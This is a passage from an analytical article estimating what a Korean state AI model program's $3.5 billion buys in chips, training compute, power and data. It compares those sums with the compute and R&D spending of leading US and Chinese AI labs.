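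The choice of number format affects how much computing the budget buys more than anything in the table. At the same utilisation, a developer that stayed with BF16 would get less than a quarter of the computing shown, and one that managed to use NVFP4 throughout would get twice the computing shown.

### Beside the largest known runs

The middle case slightly exceeds the largest training run on public record. According to Epoch AI, that run used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. So $3.5 billion buys one training run of a size that only the richest labs could manage in 2025.

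It won't be an unusual size by the time Korea gets there. The first model above 10²⁶ FLOP was xAI's Grok 3 in February 2025, and Epoch AI projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027. It also estimates that the compute behind frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. If the largest runs kept to that pace from Grok 4 onward, the record in December 2027 would be

5 × 10²⁶ × 5^2.4 = 2.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP,

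about 45 times Korea's middle case.

That comparison is probably too gloomy, because strong models don't always need record amounts of compute. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, cites a recent disclosure by Anthropic that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and many used considerably less. The figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and a program rewards the successful attempts. Even the smallest entry in the table above is nearly twice 10²⁶ FLOP.

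Vladimir Nesov replied to the post that "most" leaves room for exceptions, and he thought Mythos and Fable had probably used more. Those exceptions matter here because Korea's model would have to match something like Fable 5.2 by the end of 2027 to come close to the Chinese leaders.

Anthropic also gets more out of each operation than a newcomer would, because it has spent years learning which data, model designs and training tasks work. A Korean developer could train with five times the compute used for a typical Claude model and still end up with a worse one, and the developer's results so far give no reason to assume otherwise. Even so, the size of the final training run looks like one of the smaller obstacles, and the compute needed to find out what to put into that run is a bigger one.

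### If the cluster is smaller, later or larger

Developers also need chips for experiments. They train many small models to compare training recipes before they commit to a big one, and they have to test the results. This work can take more compute than the final training run. Epoch AI concluded that OpenAI's GPT-5 had a smaller final run than GPT-4.5 but probably took more compute to develop, counting experiments.

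| Change to the middle case | Compute for the final run |
|---|---|
| No change | 5.4 × 10²⁶ |
| Half the chips reserved for experiments | 2.7 × 10²⁶ |
| Cloud companies keep a third of the chips | 3.6 × 10²⁶ |
| Chips split among three sites, run uses one | 1.8 × 10²⁶ |
| Private money doubles the cluster | 1.1 × 10²⁷ |
| Doubled cluster, half reserved for experiments | 5.4 × 10²⁶ |
| Delivery slips six months | 5.4 × 10²⁶, but six months later |

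A developer can also split the cluster's time between experiments and the main training run. At 30% utilisation the 10,000 GPUs supply about 1.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP a year, and a 120-day run on all of them uses a third of that. The other eight months could go to experiments. But experiments have to come before the run they inform, so they would delay it, and the developer may not have time to wait.

The table's three-site scenario is a real possibility. In 2026 the ministry divided its 2,016 Rubin GPUs equally between Naver Cloud and Samsung SDS. Splitting GPUs this way works well for serving many small users but poorly for one big training run, because GPUs in different buildings exchange data much more slowly than GPUs in the same hall. Labs can train across several sites, but they have to learn how to do it well.

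The doubling assumes that private investors put in as much as the state and spend the same share on chips. They may spend a smaller share on chips, because private money also has to cover most of the payroll.

A delay would postpone the training run without shrinking it, which is arguably worse than a smaller run. If the chips start running in January 2028, a 120-day run would end around the start of May, leaving time for testing before June. If the chips arrive six months late, it would end around the start of November. At the average pace of recent years, the best models would gain about seven points on Epoch's index in those six months, and frontier compute would grow 2.2-fold.

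January 2028 is a guess based on the previous purchase. For that purchase, the ministry chose its suppliers in June 2026, planned to order the same month, and expected Vera Rubin services in the first half of 2027. Bae already expected the Rubin chips to be "a bit delayed". The first Vera Rubin systems had reached Korea by late November, according to 이데일리's *B200 1.9만장·베라 루빈 국내 도입…NIPA, 내년 AI 산업 풀스택 지원* (2026).

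Nvidia's output should not delay Korea this time. 박 (2026), in *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'*, reported that the company now ships more than 1,000 Vera Rubin racks a month. Korea needs 139, or about four days of shipments. Other governments are also waiting for supply, including Japan, whose national project for robotics and other physical AI plans to use 27,500 Rubin GPUs.

The developer can start work while it waits. The government intends to start with 7,000 GPUs it already holds, then draw on another 8,000 from the pool it rents out to companies and researchers, according to *과기정통부, 내년 AI 예산 85% 증액…9.4조 투입해 모델·산업·국민 AI 키운다* (장, 2026). If all 15,000 were as fast as B200s, they would equal about 4,300 Rubin GPUs and could in theory complete a 120-day training run of 2.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. They are probably spread across several sites and better suited to experiments, which are what a new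 team needs in its first months.

### Power draw

Ten thousand Rubin GPUs need roughly 25 to 43 megawatts. The lower figure comes from Nvidia, which fits 40,000 of them into a 100-megawatt data center. The higher one comes from Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72*, a server maker's design that allows 5 megawatts for every 1,152 GPUs:

10,000 ÷ 1,152 × 5 = 43 megawatts.

The Nvidia and Supermicro figures differ mainly in how much spare capacity they leave. Nvidia's works out to 2.5 kilowatts per GPU with everything included. Supermicro sizes the cooling for 227 kilowatts per rack, or 3.2 per GPU, before adding pumps and other equipment. Nvidia's design presumably relies on software to prevent the chips from all drawing full power at once. A cautious planner would ask for 43.

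That is about 4% of the 1.1 gigawatts at the data center Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. It is still a lot to find at short notice in Korea, where an industry source told 최 that data centers were short of space for so many new machines.

Electricity is a minor cost beside the chips. At the American industrial price Wing gives, 9.17 cents per kilowatt-hour, running 43 megawatts all year would cost $35 million. Renting space in an American data center costs about $196 per kilowatt per month, or about $74 million a year for 139 racks. Four years of both would cost about $440 million, or $44,000 per GPU. Korean prices will differ, but a cost of that size would fit within the unexplained part of the $285,000.

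### Buying or renting

The government could have rented the computing, as it did for some of the Dokpamo teams. Kan and colleagues reported that it rented the equivalent of about 3,000 H100s, an older Nvidia chip, from SK Telecom and Naver for the first round.

Wing lists a rental price from about $10.50 an hour for each GPU in a GB200 rack, a Blackwell system. Matching 10,000 Rubin GPUs would take about 35,000 of those:

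35,000 × $10.50 × 8,760 hours = $3.2 billion a year.

At that price, buying for $2.85 billion pays for itself in less than 11 months.

Large customers get discounts. The government's plans give a rough check on the Korean price. If the whole 250 billion won chatbot budget went to a year's rent for its roughly 2,000 GPUs, which 서 identified as B200s, each would cost about $10.60 an hour. Some of the budget has other uses, so the actual price must be lower. Even at half the listed price, or $5.25 an hour, buying would become cheaper than renting after 21 months.

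To make renting cheaper over four years of constant use, the price would have to fall below

$285,000 ÷ 35,040 hours ÷ 3.5 = $2.32 an hour.

That could happen late in the period as newer chips push down the rent on older ones, but it is far from current prices.

Renting looks better if Korea wants only one model. A 120-day run on 35,000 rented Blackwell GPUs would cost about $1.1 billion at the listed price. The developer also wouldn't have to wait for a new data center, if a supplier had 35,000 GPUs available in one place. Buying makes sense if the developer keeps the chips in steady use for years, running experiments and training later models. The government has funded the hardware for this but not yet the experiments and training.

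### What a trillion tokens could be

The other large item is training data, at 800 billion won for 2027. That is about 27 times the equivalent budget for 2026, which 장 reported was 30 billion won.

At 0.8 won per token, a book of 100,000 words comes to

133,000 tokens × 0.8 won = 107,000 won, or about $79.

Most books cost less than that in a shop, so the budget would be generous for licensing existing text, although a publisher may want more for training rights than for a copy. The budget could in principle pay for 7.5 million such books. The same rate is too low to hire experts to write new text, because an author would earn only 59 cents for a 750-word page.

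Dokpamo's first round gives some idea of what officials might buy. According to Kan and colleagues, the government spent about $45 million on data. Most of the money went to Korean companies for books, news articles and video broadcasts, which all the teams shared along with some government records. Each team also got about $2 million to buy its own data. The new budget is 13 times what the first round spent on data. Korea may not have 13 times as much good text to sell, so some of the money will probably go abroad or into other kinds of data.

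Machine-written text is one possible use of the 800 billion won, but generating it would cost far less than that. A model with 100 billion active parameters needs about two FLOP per active parameter to write a token, so a trillion tokens take 2 × 10²³ FLOP. Even at 5% utilisation, the new cluster could produce them in under seven hours. Making sure the text is correct is the expensive part, and some of the money could help with that.

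DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens in 2024, and Alibaba used about 36 trillion for Qwen3 in 2025. Nvidia's example of a large training job for Vera Rubin uses 100 trillion. The purchased data would equal 7% of DeepSeek's total, 3% of Alibaba's and 1% of Nvidia's. Developers can train a model on their best text several times, so the purchased data could have an influence larger than its share, especially on the model's knowledge of Korean language and history.

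Korean models most lack skill at long tasks that involve using software. LG's and Upstage's latest models scored zero on one of the main tests of this. Training on ordinary text does little to improve that skill. The models need tasks to practice on, each with an automatic way to check the result. Assume, for illustration, that an expert charges $200 to write one. A tenth of the data budget would then buy nearly 300,000 tasks. At 5,000 tokens each, they would total about 1.5 billion tokens, or 0.15% of the official target. If the ministry judges the data purchase by its token count, the developer will have a strong incentive to buy books instead.

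## What leading US labs spend

Commentators usually show how far ahead the American companies are by comparing Korea's $3.5 billion, the budget for one model, with the total capital spending of a company such as Alphabet, Google's parent. Alphabet plans to spend up to $205 billion in 2026, but that includes data centers that also run web search, YouTube and other companies' software.

A fairer comparison uses three figures for each lab. The cost of a final training run covers only the computing for the run that produces a released model. R&D compute covers a year of experiments and training, but not the computing used to serve customers. Capital spending is what the data centers' owner pays for chips, buildings and other long-lived assets, regardless of who uses them. The largest of these figures is about 400 times the smallest, so how far behind Korea appears depends largely on which measure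 is used.

### The price of one run

Epoch AI estimates that the record training run, for xAI's Grok 4, took 246 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s and cost $490 million, or about $2 per chip-hour. The estimate is rough because it starts from what is known about Grok 3 and assumes how much xAI scaled up.

Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses Epoch AI's database to chart the record cost of a training run over time. In July 2026, the record was still in the hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4 in 2023.

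Many strong models cost less than the record. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, a fifth of Grok 4's total, so at Grok 4's price per operation they would have cost at most about $100 million each. Meta's largest disclosed run of 2025 used 32,000 H100s to train Llama 4 Behemoth, which the company never released. At $2 per chip per hour, 100 days on those chips would cost about $150 million. Google doesn't publish the cost of its Gemini runs.

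Korea can afford a training run on the scale of Grok 4's. If the new chips last four years, a 120-day run on all 10,000 of them would use up about $234 million of their value. The run would use slightly more computing than Grok 4's did, at less than half the estimated cost, mainly because the chips are two generations newer.

### What the experiments cost

The final training run accounts for a small part of what a lab spends on R&D compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared the two for OpenAI and for two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to disclose their R&D compute when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange.

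The estimated cost of the final training runs is the number of chip-hours they used multiplied by a rental price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The chip-hours were calculated from each released model's training compute and an assumed chip efficiency. Each year of spending was matched with the models released in the year starting one quarter later, because a lab pays to develop a model before releasing it.

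| Company | Yearly R&D compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |

OpenAI's final training runs, including the one for GPT-4.5, cost about $500 million altogether. Leading US labs also spent money on trial runs of various sizes, machine-written training data, basic research and models they never released.

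Companies that are behind may need fewer experiments because they can copy what already works, but the evidence is mixed. MiniMax's higher share fits this idea, and Anthropic has accused the company of training on millions of Claude's answers. Z.ai's share does not fit, and MiniMax's is uncertain because about 40% of its estimated training cost comes from a video model whose compute Denain and Wu had to guess within a wide range. Without that model, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%, which they consider an underestimate because the R&D total still includes the video research.

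For Korea, this means a 120-day final run is too optimistic if the 10,000 chips must also handle all other work. It would take a third of the cluster's year, a larger share than at any of the three companies. At OpenAI's 9.6%, the final run would last 35 days and use about 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and at MiniMax's 22.6%, it would last 82 days and use about 3.7 × 10²⁶. These percentages are shares of spending. The final run's share of computation is probably higher, because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently.

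### A year of R&D compute

OpenAI spent $16.3 billion on computing in 2025, and about half of it, $8 billion, went to R&D, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Where's Your Ed At's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* first reported on the company's leaked audited accounts, which the Financial Times verified. The accounts show total R&D expenses of $19.18 billion, including salaries, and TechSpot reported that $10.59 billion of that went to Microsoft. Microsoft was OpenAI's main supplier of computing, so R&D computing may have cost more than $10 billion, which is above Epoch AI's figure.

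OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026. If the even split holds, $25 billion of that would go to R&D. The R&D figure could be higher, because Sacra, a research firm that tracks private companies, cites a projection of $14.1 billion for running OpenAI's models that year, which would leave almost $36 billion for everything else.

Anthropic disclosed its spending in the prospectus it filed in October 2026, before selling shares to the public. Its compute and infrastructure expense was $8.945 billion in the first half of the year, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026). Most of this was for R&D, and less than a third went to serving customers (Downing, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, 2026). That suggests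 Anthropic spent around $6 billion on R&D compute in six months.

Spending then rose steeply. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter. If the fourth quarter is no lower, the year's total is roughly $30 billion, of which R&D would account for $20 billion if its share is still two-thirds. That share may have fallen as sales grew, which would lower the R&D estimate, but higher spending in the fourth quarter would raise it.

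The other three labs belong to larger companies that don't publish such a figure, so their numbers are much softer.

Alphabet reports a line of shared costs that is mostly AI research. It came to $16.76 billion in 2025 and $5.4 billion in the first quarter of 2026, which is an annual rate of about $22 billion. The line also covers researchers' pay and some legal and charitable spending. If half of it is computing, Google DeepMind spends about $11 billion a year on computing. Epoch AI thinks Google gets computing for less than half of what OpenAI pays, because Google designs many of its own chips and doesn't pay a cloud company's profit margin. If Epoch is right, the computing Google gets for $11 billion would cost OpenAI more than $22 billion.

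xAI, which now belongs to the rocket company SpaceX, is the smallest of the five. SpaceX's own prospectus shows that the yearly write-down on its GPUs rose by $1.67 billion in 2025, and that its R&D spending on infrastructure and cloud computing rose by $1.44 billion. Those increases add up to $3.1 billion. All of its AI research in 2024, including salaries, cost under $1.2 billion. If most of the GPU write-down was for research, xAI's R&D compute in 2025 was therefore somewhere between $3 billion and $4.3 billion.

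The best available estimate of what Meta spends on computing for R&D is an upper limit of about $12 billion a year. Its AI lab had the equivalent of about a million H100s at the end of 2025, and the estimate is the cost of renting that many at $1.34 an hour each, the price Epoch AI assumes for Meta's cloud contracts. Some of those chips are used to run models for users, so the R&D portion must cost less.

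Counting chips avoids the problem of prices. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025, and OpenAI used about half of those for R&D. On the same measure, which compares chips by their rated 8-bit speed, Korea's 10,000 Rubin GPUs equal about 88,000 H100s. The Korean cluster would be about a tenth the size of the fleet OpenAI used for R&D two years earlier.

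### Why capital spending misleads

Anthropic's capital spending in the first half of 2026 was $482 million (Tully 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*). Korea's US$3.5 billion program is about seven times that. This doesn't mean Korea is outspending Anthropic, because Anthropic rents nearly all its computing, and the capital spending on it is recorded in the accounts of providers such as Amazon and Google.

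Those cloud providers also have many other customers. An October 2026 Fortune report on fears about AI spending put planned spending for the year at about $220 billion for Amazon, up to $205 billion for Alphabet, about $170 billion for Microsoft and up to $145 billion for Meta, a total of up to about $740 billion. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) notes that some of the industry's capital spending pays for future capacity and for keeping existing systems running.

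About half of Alphabet's AI computing goes to Google Cloud, which sells some of it to outside companies. Epoch AI estimates that DeepMind used about 46% of Alphabet's working chips at the end of 2025, with a range of 32% to 67%. That share includes the chips used to answer Gemini users' questions. DeepMind's research and training probably took about a quarter of Alphabet's chips. If the same share applies to new spending, about $51 billion of Alphabet's $205 billion is for DeepMind's R&D.

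That is still far more than the $11 billion above, because capital spending covers several years of computing. A company counts the full cost of a chip as capital spending in the year of purchase, but spreads that cost over the chip's working life in its expenses.

Meta's capital spending also covers much more than language models. In early 2025 the company said most of that year's capital spending would go to its core business, which includes the systems that choose posts and advertisements for Facebook and Instagram. Improving the advertising system earns Meta a lot of money but doesn't improve its language models.

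SpaceX owns an AI lab and also rents computing capacity to other labs. Anthropic pays it $1.25 billion a month for one of its two data centers near Memphis and part of the other. Google agreed to pay $920 million a month from October 2026 for 110,000 GPUs, or about $11.50 per GPU-hour. The Google contract costs $11 billion a year, about three times the cost of the whole Korean program.

The table below collects the figures. "Disclosed" means the company published the number or an executive testified to it, "reported" means it comes from the press, and "estimated" means outsiders calculated it, often using the rough arithmetic above.

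| Lab | One final run | Yearly R&D compute | Capital spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | under $500 million in 2024 (estimated) | $8 billion in 2025, $25 billion in 2026 (estimated) | rents; Microsoft plans $170 billion in 2026 (reported) |
| Anthropic | up to $100 million for most 2026 models (estimated) | $20 billion in 2026 (estimated) | $482 million in the first half of 2026 (disclosed); Amazon plans $220 billion (reported) |
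| Google DeepMind | none published | $11 billion in 2026 (estimated) | Alphabet plans up to $205 billion in 2026 (reported) |
| Meta | $150 million in 2025 (estimated) | under $12 billion at the end of 2025 (estimated) | up to $145 billion planned for 2026 (reported) |
| xAI | $490 million in 2025 (estimated) | $3 billion to $4.3 billion in 2025 (estimated) | about $38 billion to date (estimated) |

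The last entry covers more than one year. SpaceX's two data centers provided about one gigawatt of computing in March 2026, and Epoch AI estimates that a typical one-gigawatt AI data center costs $38 billion up front.

### How fast the bills are growing

By the time Korea's chips are running, probably around January 2028, all these figures will be out of date.

The labs' computing bills are growing fastest. OpenAI's rose from $6.8 billion in 2024 to $16.3 billion in 2025, and the company plans to spend $50 billion in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that these bills are tripling each year at OpenAI and quadrupling at Anthropic, which spent only $433 million in 2023.

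Anthropic's bill can't keep quadrupling for long. If it did, it would rise from $30 billion to $480 billion in 2028. Anthropic's prospectus lists commitments to buy computing over several years, which reporters have counted differently. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, gave the lowest total, Tully counted $630 billion, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put them at roughly $800 billion. Tully added that Anthropic cannot cancel 70% of his total, or $441 billion. If its bill kept quadrupling, Anthropic would spend more than that $441 billion in 2028 alone.

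OpenAI's bill would reach $450 billion if it kept tripling. According to Sacra, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI expects to burn $278 billion of cash between 2026 and 2030, so customers would have to cover most of that bill.

It seems safer to assume that total computing bills will double every year, reaching $200 billion for OpenAI and $120 billion for Anthropic in 2028. Even these figures may be too low, because lenders seem willing to finance more. Epoch AI studied how Anthropic finances its data centers and concluded that money is unlikely to be the immediate limit. Investors lend against Anthropic's promise of long-term payments, and suppliers such as Google and Broadcom take on part of the risk.

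Labs can also grow faster than the industry for a while by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI found that the leading labs still use less than half of all AI computing.

Capital spending is growing more slowly. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) put the largest technology companies' total at $156.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026, up 11% from the quarter before. It projected more than $1 trillion for 2027. That fits growth of about 40% a year, which would double 2026 spending by 2028.

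The cost of the most expensive training run has grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, according to Epoch AI, but Poleg puts the rise since GPT-4 at tenfold, or only about twofold a year. If the cost doubles twice from Grok 4's $490 million, the most expensive run in 2028 will cost about $2 billion.

### The ratios

The next table shows how many days of American spending the Korean money would cover. An equal amount of private money would double the program to $6.93 billion. The 2028 columns are based on the assumption that capital spending doubles from its 2026 level and that R&D compute doubles every year.

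| US spending | Amount | $3.46 billion covers | With private match | $3.46 billion in 2028 | With match in 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, all capital spending | $205 billion (2026) | 6 days | 12 days | 3 days | 6 days |
| Meta, all capital spending | $145 billion (2026) | 9 days | 17 days | 4 days | 9 days |
| Alphabet, capital spending for DeepMind's R&D | $51 billion (2026) | 25 days | 49 days | 12 days | 25 days |
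| OpenAI, R&D compute | $25 billion (2026) | 51 days | 101 days | 13 days | 25 days |
| Anthropic, R&D compute | $20 billion (2026) | 63 days | 126 days | 16 days | 32 days |
| Google DeepMind, R&D compute | $11 billion (2026) | 115 days | 230 days | 29 days | 57 days |
| xAI, R&D compute | $3.5 billion (2025) | 1 year | 2 years | 45 days | 90 days |
| Record training run | $490 million (2025) | 7 runs | 14 runs | 1.8 runs | 3.5 runs |

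The R&D rows are the more useful comparison for judging whether Korea can train a competitive model, because they cover the work the Korean developer will have to do. Korea's US$3.5 billion equals about two months of R&D spending at Anthropic's or OpenAI's current rate, which is small but not absurdly so. The least useful comparison is with Alphabet, which spends that amount in six days.

Those rows still overstate Korea's position. They compare a one-off sum with what the American labs spend every year, and a sixth of the Korean money is for data. The chip money comes to about $710 million a year over four years. That would pay for ten days of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2026, and less than three days in 2028 if OpenAI's bill doubles twice. Private matching funds would at most double the Korean amount.

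xAI is the most encouraging case for Korea. It was founded in 2023, and two years later it produced a frontier model with an R&D compute bill that year roughly equal to the entire Korean program. But it already had about 200,000 H100 equivalents at the end of 2024, more than twice what the Korean cluster will have, and it was chasing slower rivals. If OpenAI's R&D compute does reach $100 billion in 2028, Korea would need to spend about $14 billion that year just to cover the same 51 days.

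## What leading Chinese labs spend

Ryu's target is China's top open models, so their developers' budgets are a better test of his goal than OpenAI's. DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax are independent labs, and available figures suggest that none of them came close to spending $3.5 billion a year on models before mid-2026. The internet giants Alibaba and ByteDance spend several times that amount a year on data centers.

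The dollar figures below use Zhipu's August 2026 rate of about 6.72 yuan to the dollar, except where a source gives its own.

### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

The best-known cost figure in Chinese AI comes from DeepSeek's technical report on its V3 model, published in December 2024. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips that Nvidia designed to satisfy American export rules. The company counted 2.788 million chip-hours and assumed a rent of $2 for each:

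2,788,000 × $2 = $5.576 million.

Pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text, took almost all of those hours. Training V3 to handle longer documents took another 119,000 hours. Post-training, the later stage that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant, took only 5,000.

DeepSeek said the $5.6 million figure excluded its earlier research and its experiments with designs, methods and data. The figure also excluded salaries and the purchase of the chips. Many people missed this in January 2025, when DeepSeek's next model, R1, became famous, and they compared the figure with the entire budgets of American labs. The right comparison is with the cost of another final training run, such as Grok 4's $490 million. Grok 4's run cost almost 90 times as much, but it used about 150 times as much computing.

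The experiments must have cost far more than the final run. If V3's final run took 12.3% of R&D compute, the share Denain and Wu found at Zhipu, developing V3 took about $45 million of computing. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek and High-Flyer, the hedge fund that created it, had $1.6 billion of servers and would spend another $944 million running them over four years. Spread over those four years, the total is about $640 million a year, though High-Flyer used some of the machines for trading.

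R1 was cheap to train because it started from V3. In a September 2025 paper in *Nature*, DeepSeek put the cost of the additional training at $294,000. The best clue to the cost of DeepSeek's later models is how much money the company has had to raise, which is discussed below.

Other Chinese developers have published enough about their models for a rough estimate of pretraining cost. Each cost in the table is the model's training compute, estimated at six FLOP per active parameter per token, multiplied by DeepSeek's cost per FLOP.

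| Model | Active parameters | Tokens | Training compute | Cost at DeepSeek's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 (December 2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | $5.6 million |
| Alibaba's largest Qwen3 (April 2025) | 22 billion | 36 trillion | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | $8.1 million |
| Moonshot's Kimi K2 (July 2025) | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | $5.1 million |
| Zhipu's GLM-5.3-Flash (August 2026) | 18 billion | 30 trillion | 3.2 × 10²⁴ | $5.5 million |

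The estimate for Kimi K2 is close to the $4.6 million that CNBC reported in November 2025 for a later version, Kimi K2 Thinking. Moonshot said the CNBC figure wasn't official and that research and experiments made the true cost hard to state.

Korea's middle case, a 120-day run on the whole cluster, is more than 100 times the size of any run in the table. The table leaves out the strongest Chinese models, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, which probably took much more computing, and it includes little of the post-training that has since become important. Even so, Korea's cluster should be large enough for the final training run of a model like these.

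DeepSeek's engineers are very good, but their chips achieved only about 17% of peak 8-bit speed while pretraining V3. At that utilisation, Korea's 120-day run would total 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, instead of 5.4 × 10²⁶ at 30%. The H800's slow links explain part of V3's low figure, but 30% still looks optimistic for a new team.

### A year at Zhipu and MiniMax

The best figures for R&D compute come from Zhipu (also called Z.ai, maker of the GLM models) and MiniMax. Both listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026 and must publish accounts.

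Zhipu's R&D expenses rose by a third from a year earlier to 2.131 billion yuan ($317 million) in the first half of 2026, according to its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026). MiniMax's more than doubled to $297 million over the same period, mainly because it bought more cloud computing for training, according to its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026).

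These totals include researchers' pay. Subtracting the pay of every employee leaves a rough figure for computing.

| First half of 2026 | Zhipu | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|
| R&D expenses | $317 million | $297 million |
| Pay for all staff | $72 million | $69 million |
| Remainder | $245 million | $228 million |
| Remainder at a yearly rate | $490 million | $456 million |
| Employees | 981 | 568 |

The method is crude because some of the staff work in sales and some of the remainder pays for data, but the result is plausible. According to nuefunnel's *The Numbers OpenAI Won't Show You*, a blog post about Zhipu's prospectus, computing made up 72% of the company's R&D expenses in the first half of 2025. At the same share, Zhipu would now spend about $457 million a year on computing.

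Some of MiniMax's computing goes to video models. 第一财经's *上半年收入超去年全年，MiniMax创始人：下一阶段拼速度和决策* (2026) reports that, according to chief executive Yan Junjie, text models get about four times the training resources of video models. If text and video models use nearly all of the company's computing, text gets about $365 million a year.

Zhipu and MiniMax spend little on long-lived assets because they rent most of their computing, as Anthropic does. Zhipu's capital spending was $58 million in the half-year, and more than nine-tenths of it went to buying one company that owned property. MiniMax reported no significant capital commitments.

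Korea's chips would cost about $710 million a year over four years, more than either company was spending on computing in early 2026. At $2 an hour, Zhipu's $490 million would rent about 28,000 H100s around the clock for a year, while Korea's 10,000 Rubin GPUs equal about 88,000 H100s. Zhipu may pay a different price, but Korea would probably have around three times as much computing.

Zhipu's progress on its budget is the best evidence in favor of Ryu's goal. Its score on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index rose from 32 with GLM-4.6 in September 2025 to 60 with GLM-5.3 in August 2026, level with Kimi K3. LG's K-EXAONE 2.0 scored 31 in August 2026, so Zhipu started about where LG is now. CnTechPost's *Chinese AI star Zhipu sees wider loss on R&D spending* (2026) put Zhipu's 2025 R&D expenses at 3.18 billion yuan. Combined with the half-year accounts, that gives 3.7 billion yuan, or about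 $550 million, for the twelve months to June 2026, including salaries. The Korean program is about six times as large.

Zhipu had been building models for years before that, but its R&D expenses from 2022 to June 2026 total only 8.1 billion yuan, about $1.2 billion. MiniMax has spent even less, about $740 million from 2024 through June 2026. It spent $253 million on R&D in 2025, up 33.8%, according to CnTechPost's *MiniMax reports 159% revenue surge in 1st post-IPO earnings* (2026), which implies $189 million in 2024.

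### The money they raised in 2026

Those budgets produced the models of mid-2026. Korea's model will compete with those of late 2027 and 2028, for which the Chinese labs have raised far more money.

Zhipu raised HK$31.4 billion (about $4 billion) by selling new shares in July 2026. That is more than the Korean program's $3.5 billion and more than three times what Zhipu had spent on R&D since 2022. The company's prepayments, mostly for computing, had already risen from 116 million yuan at the end of 2025 to 1.24 billion yuan at the end of June 2026.

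MiniMax raised HK$16 billion ($2 billion) the same month. It intends to spend 80% of the money on AI infrastructure and model research, according to Caixin's *Chinese AI Developer MiniMax Raises HK$16 Billion From Equity, Convertible Bond Sale* (2026).

DeepSeek first took outside money in 2026. 智东西's *估值4814亿！曝DeepSeek启动第二轮融资，V4正式版要来了* (2026), relaying a Financial Times report, put its first round at about $7 billion, completed around the end of May. Dina (2026), in *China’s AI funding surge mints a unicorn every 5 days*, gave $7.4 billion. By October, DeepSeek had reportedly doubled its target for a second round to about 100 billion yuan ($15 billion) for training, computing and hiring (Global Times' *DeepSeek plans to raise $15b in new funding round* (2026)). The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* put the completed round at nearly $16 billion and reported that powerful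 state-backed institutions had invested, so Korea is not the only country putting public money into a model developer's shares.

The two rounds come to about $23 billion, nearly seven times the Korean program. DeepSeek has been recruiting people to build a gigawatt-scale computing park, while the Korean cluster would need at most 43 megawatts. To indicate the cost, 智东西 cited another Chinese company's plan to build a one-gigawatt center for 24.5 billion yuan ($3.6 billion). That sum presumably excludes most of the chips, since Epoch AI estimates that a typical AI data center of that size costs ten times as much.

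An industry analyst cited by Global Times believed that DeepSeek was already training models with more than 2 trillion parameters, and expected most leading Chinese models to reach 5 trillion to 8 trillion in 2027. If they do, the training runs in the table above will soon be small by comparison.

Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models that Korea most needs to match, publishes no accounts. At the end of 2025, before releasing Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro, it raised $500 million and told staff that it held more than 10 billion yuan in cash, then about $1.4 billion. Its yearly spending on R&D compute was therefore probably well below $3.5 billion when it started on those models, but public information doesn't support a closer estimate.

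### Alibaba and ByteDance

The large platforms report or plan their spending as a single company-wide total. In February 2025 Alibaba promised to spend 380 billion yuan, then about $53 billion, on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, an average of nearly $18 billion a year. The Financial Times reported in December 2025 that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, planned capital spending of 160 billion yuan, or $23 billion, for 2026, with a little over half for AI chips. Both plans are at least a year old, and actual spending may well be higher.

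Much of this spending has nothing to do with building better models. Alibaba rents out computing to other companies, and ByteDance needs chips to choose videos for its users and to run its chatbot. Alphabet probably puts a quarter of its spending into developing models. If the same share applies to the Chinese companies, which is a guess, Alibaba would spend $4.4 billion a year on development and ByteDance $5.8 billion. Each would then spend more every year than Korea's one-time budget of $3.5 billion.

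If Ryu's "top open models" means those of Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu, Korea is competing with companies that until recently had less money than it does. If Alibaba or ByteDance releases the best open model, Korea will have to get more out of each dollar than a rich competitor does.

### Why following costs less

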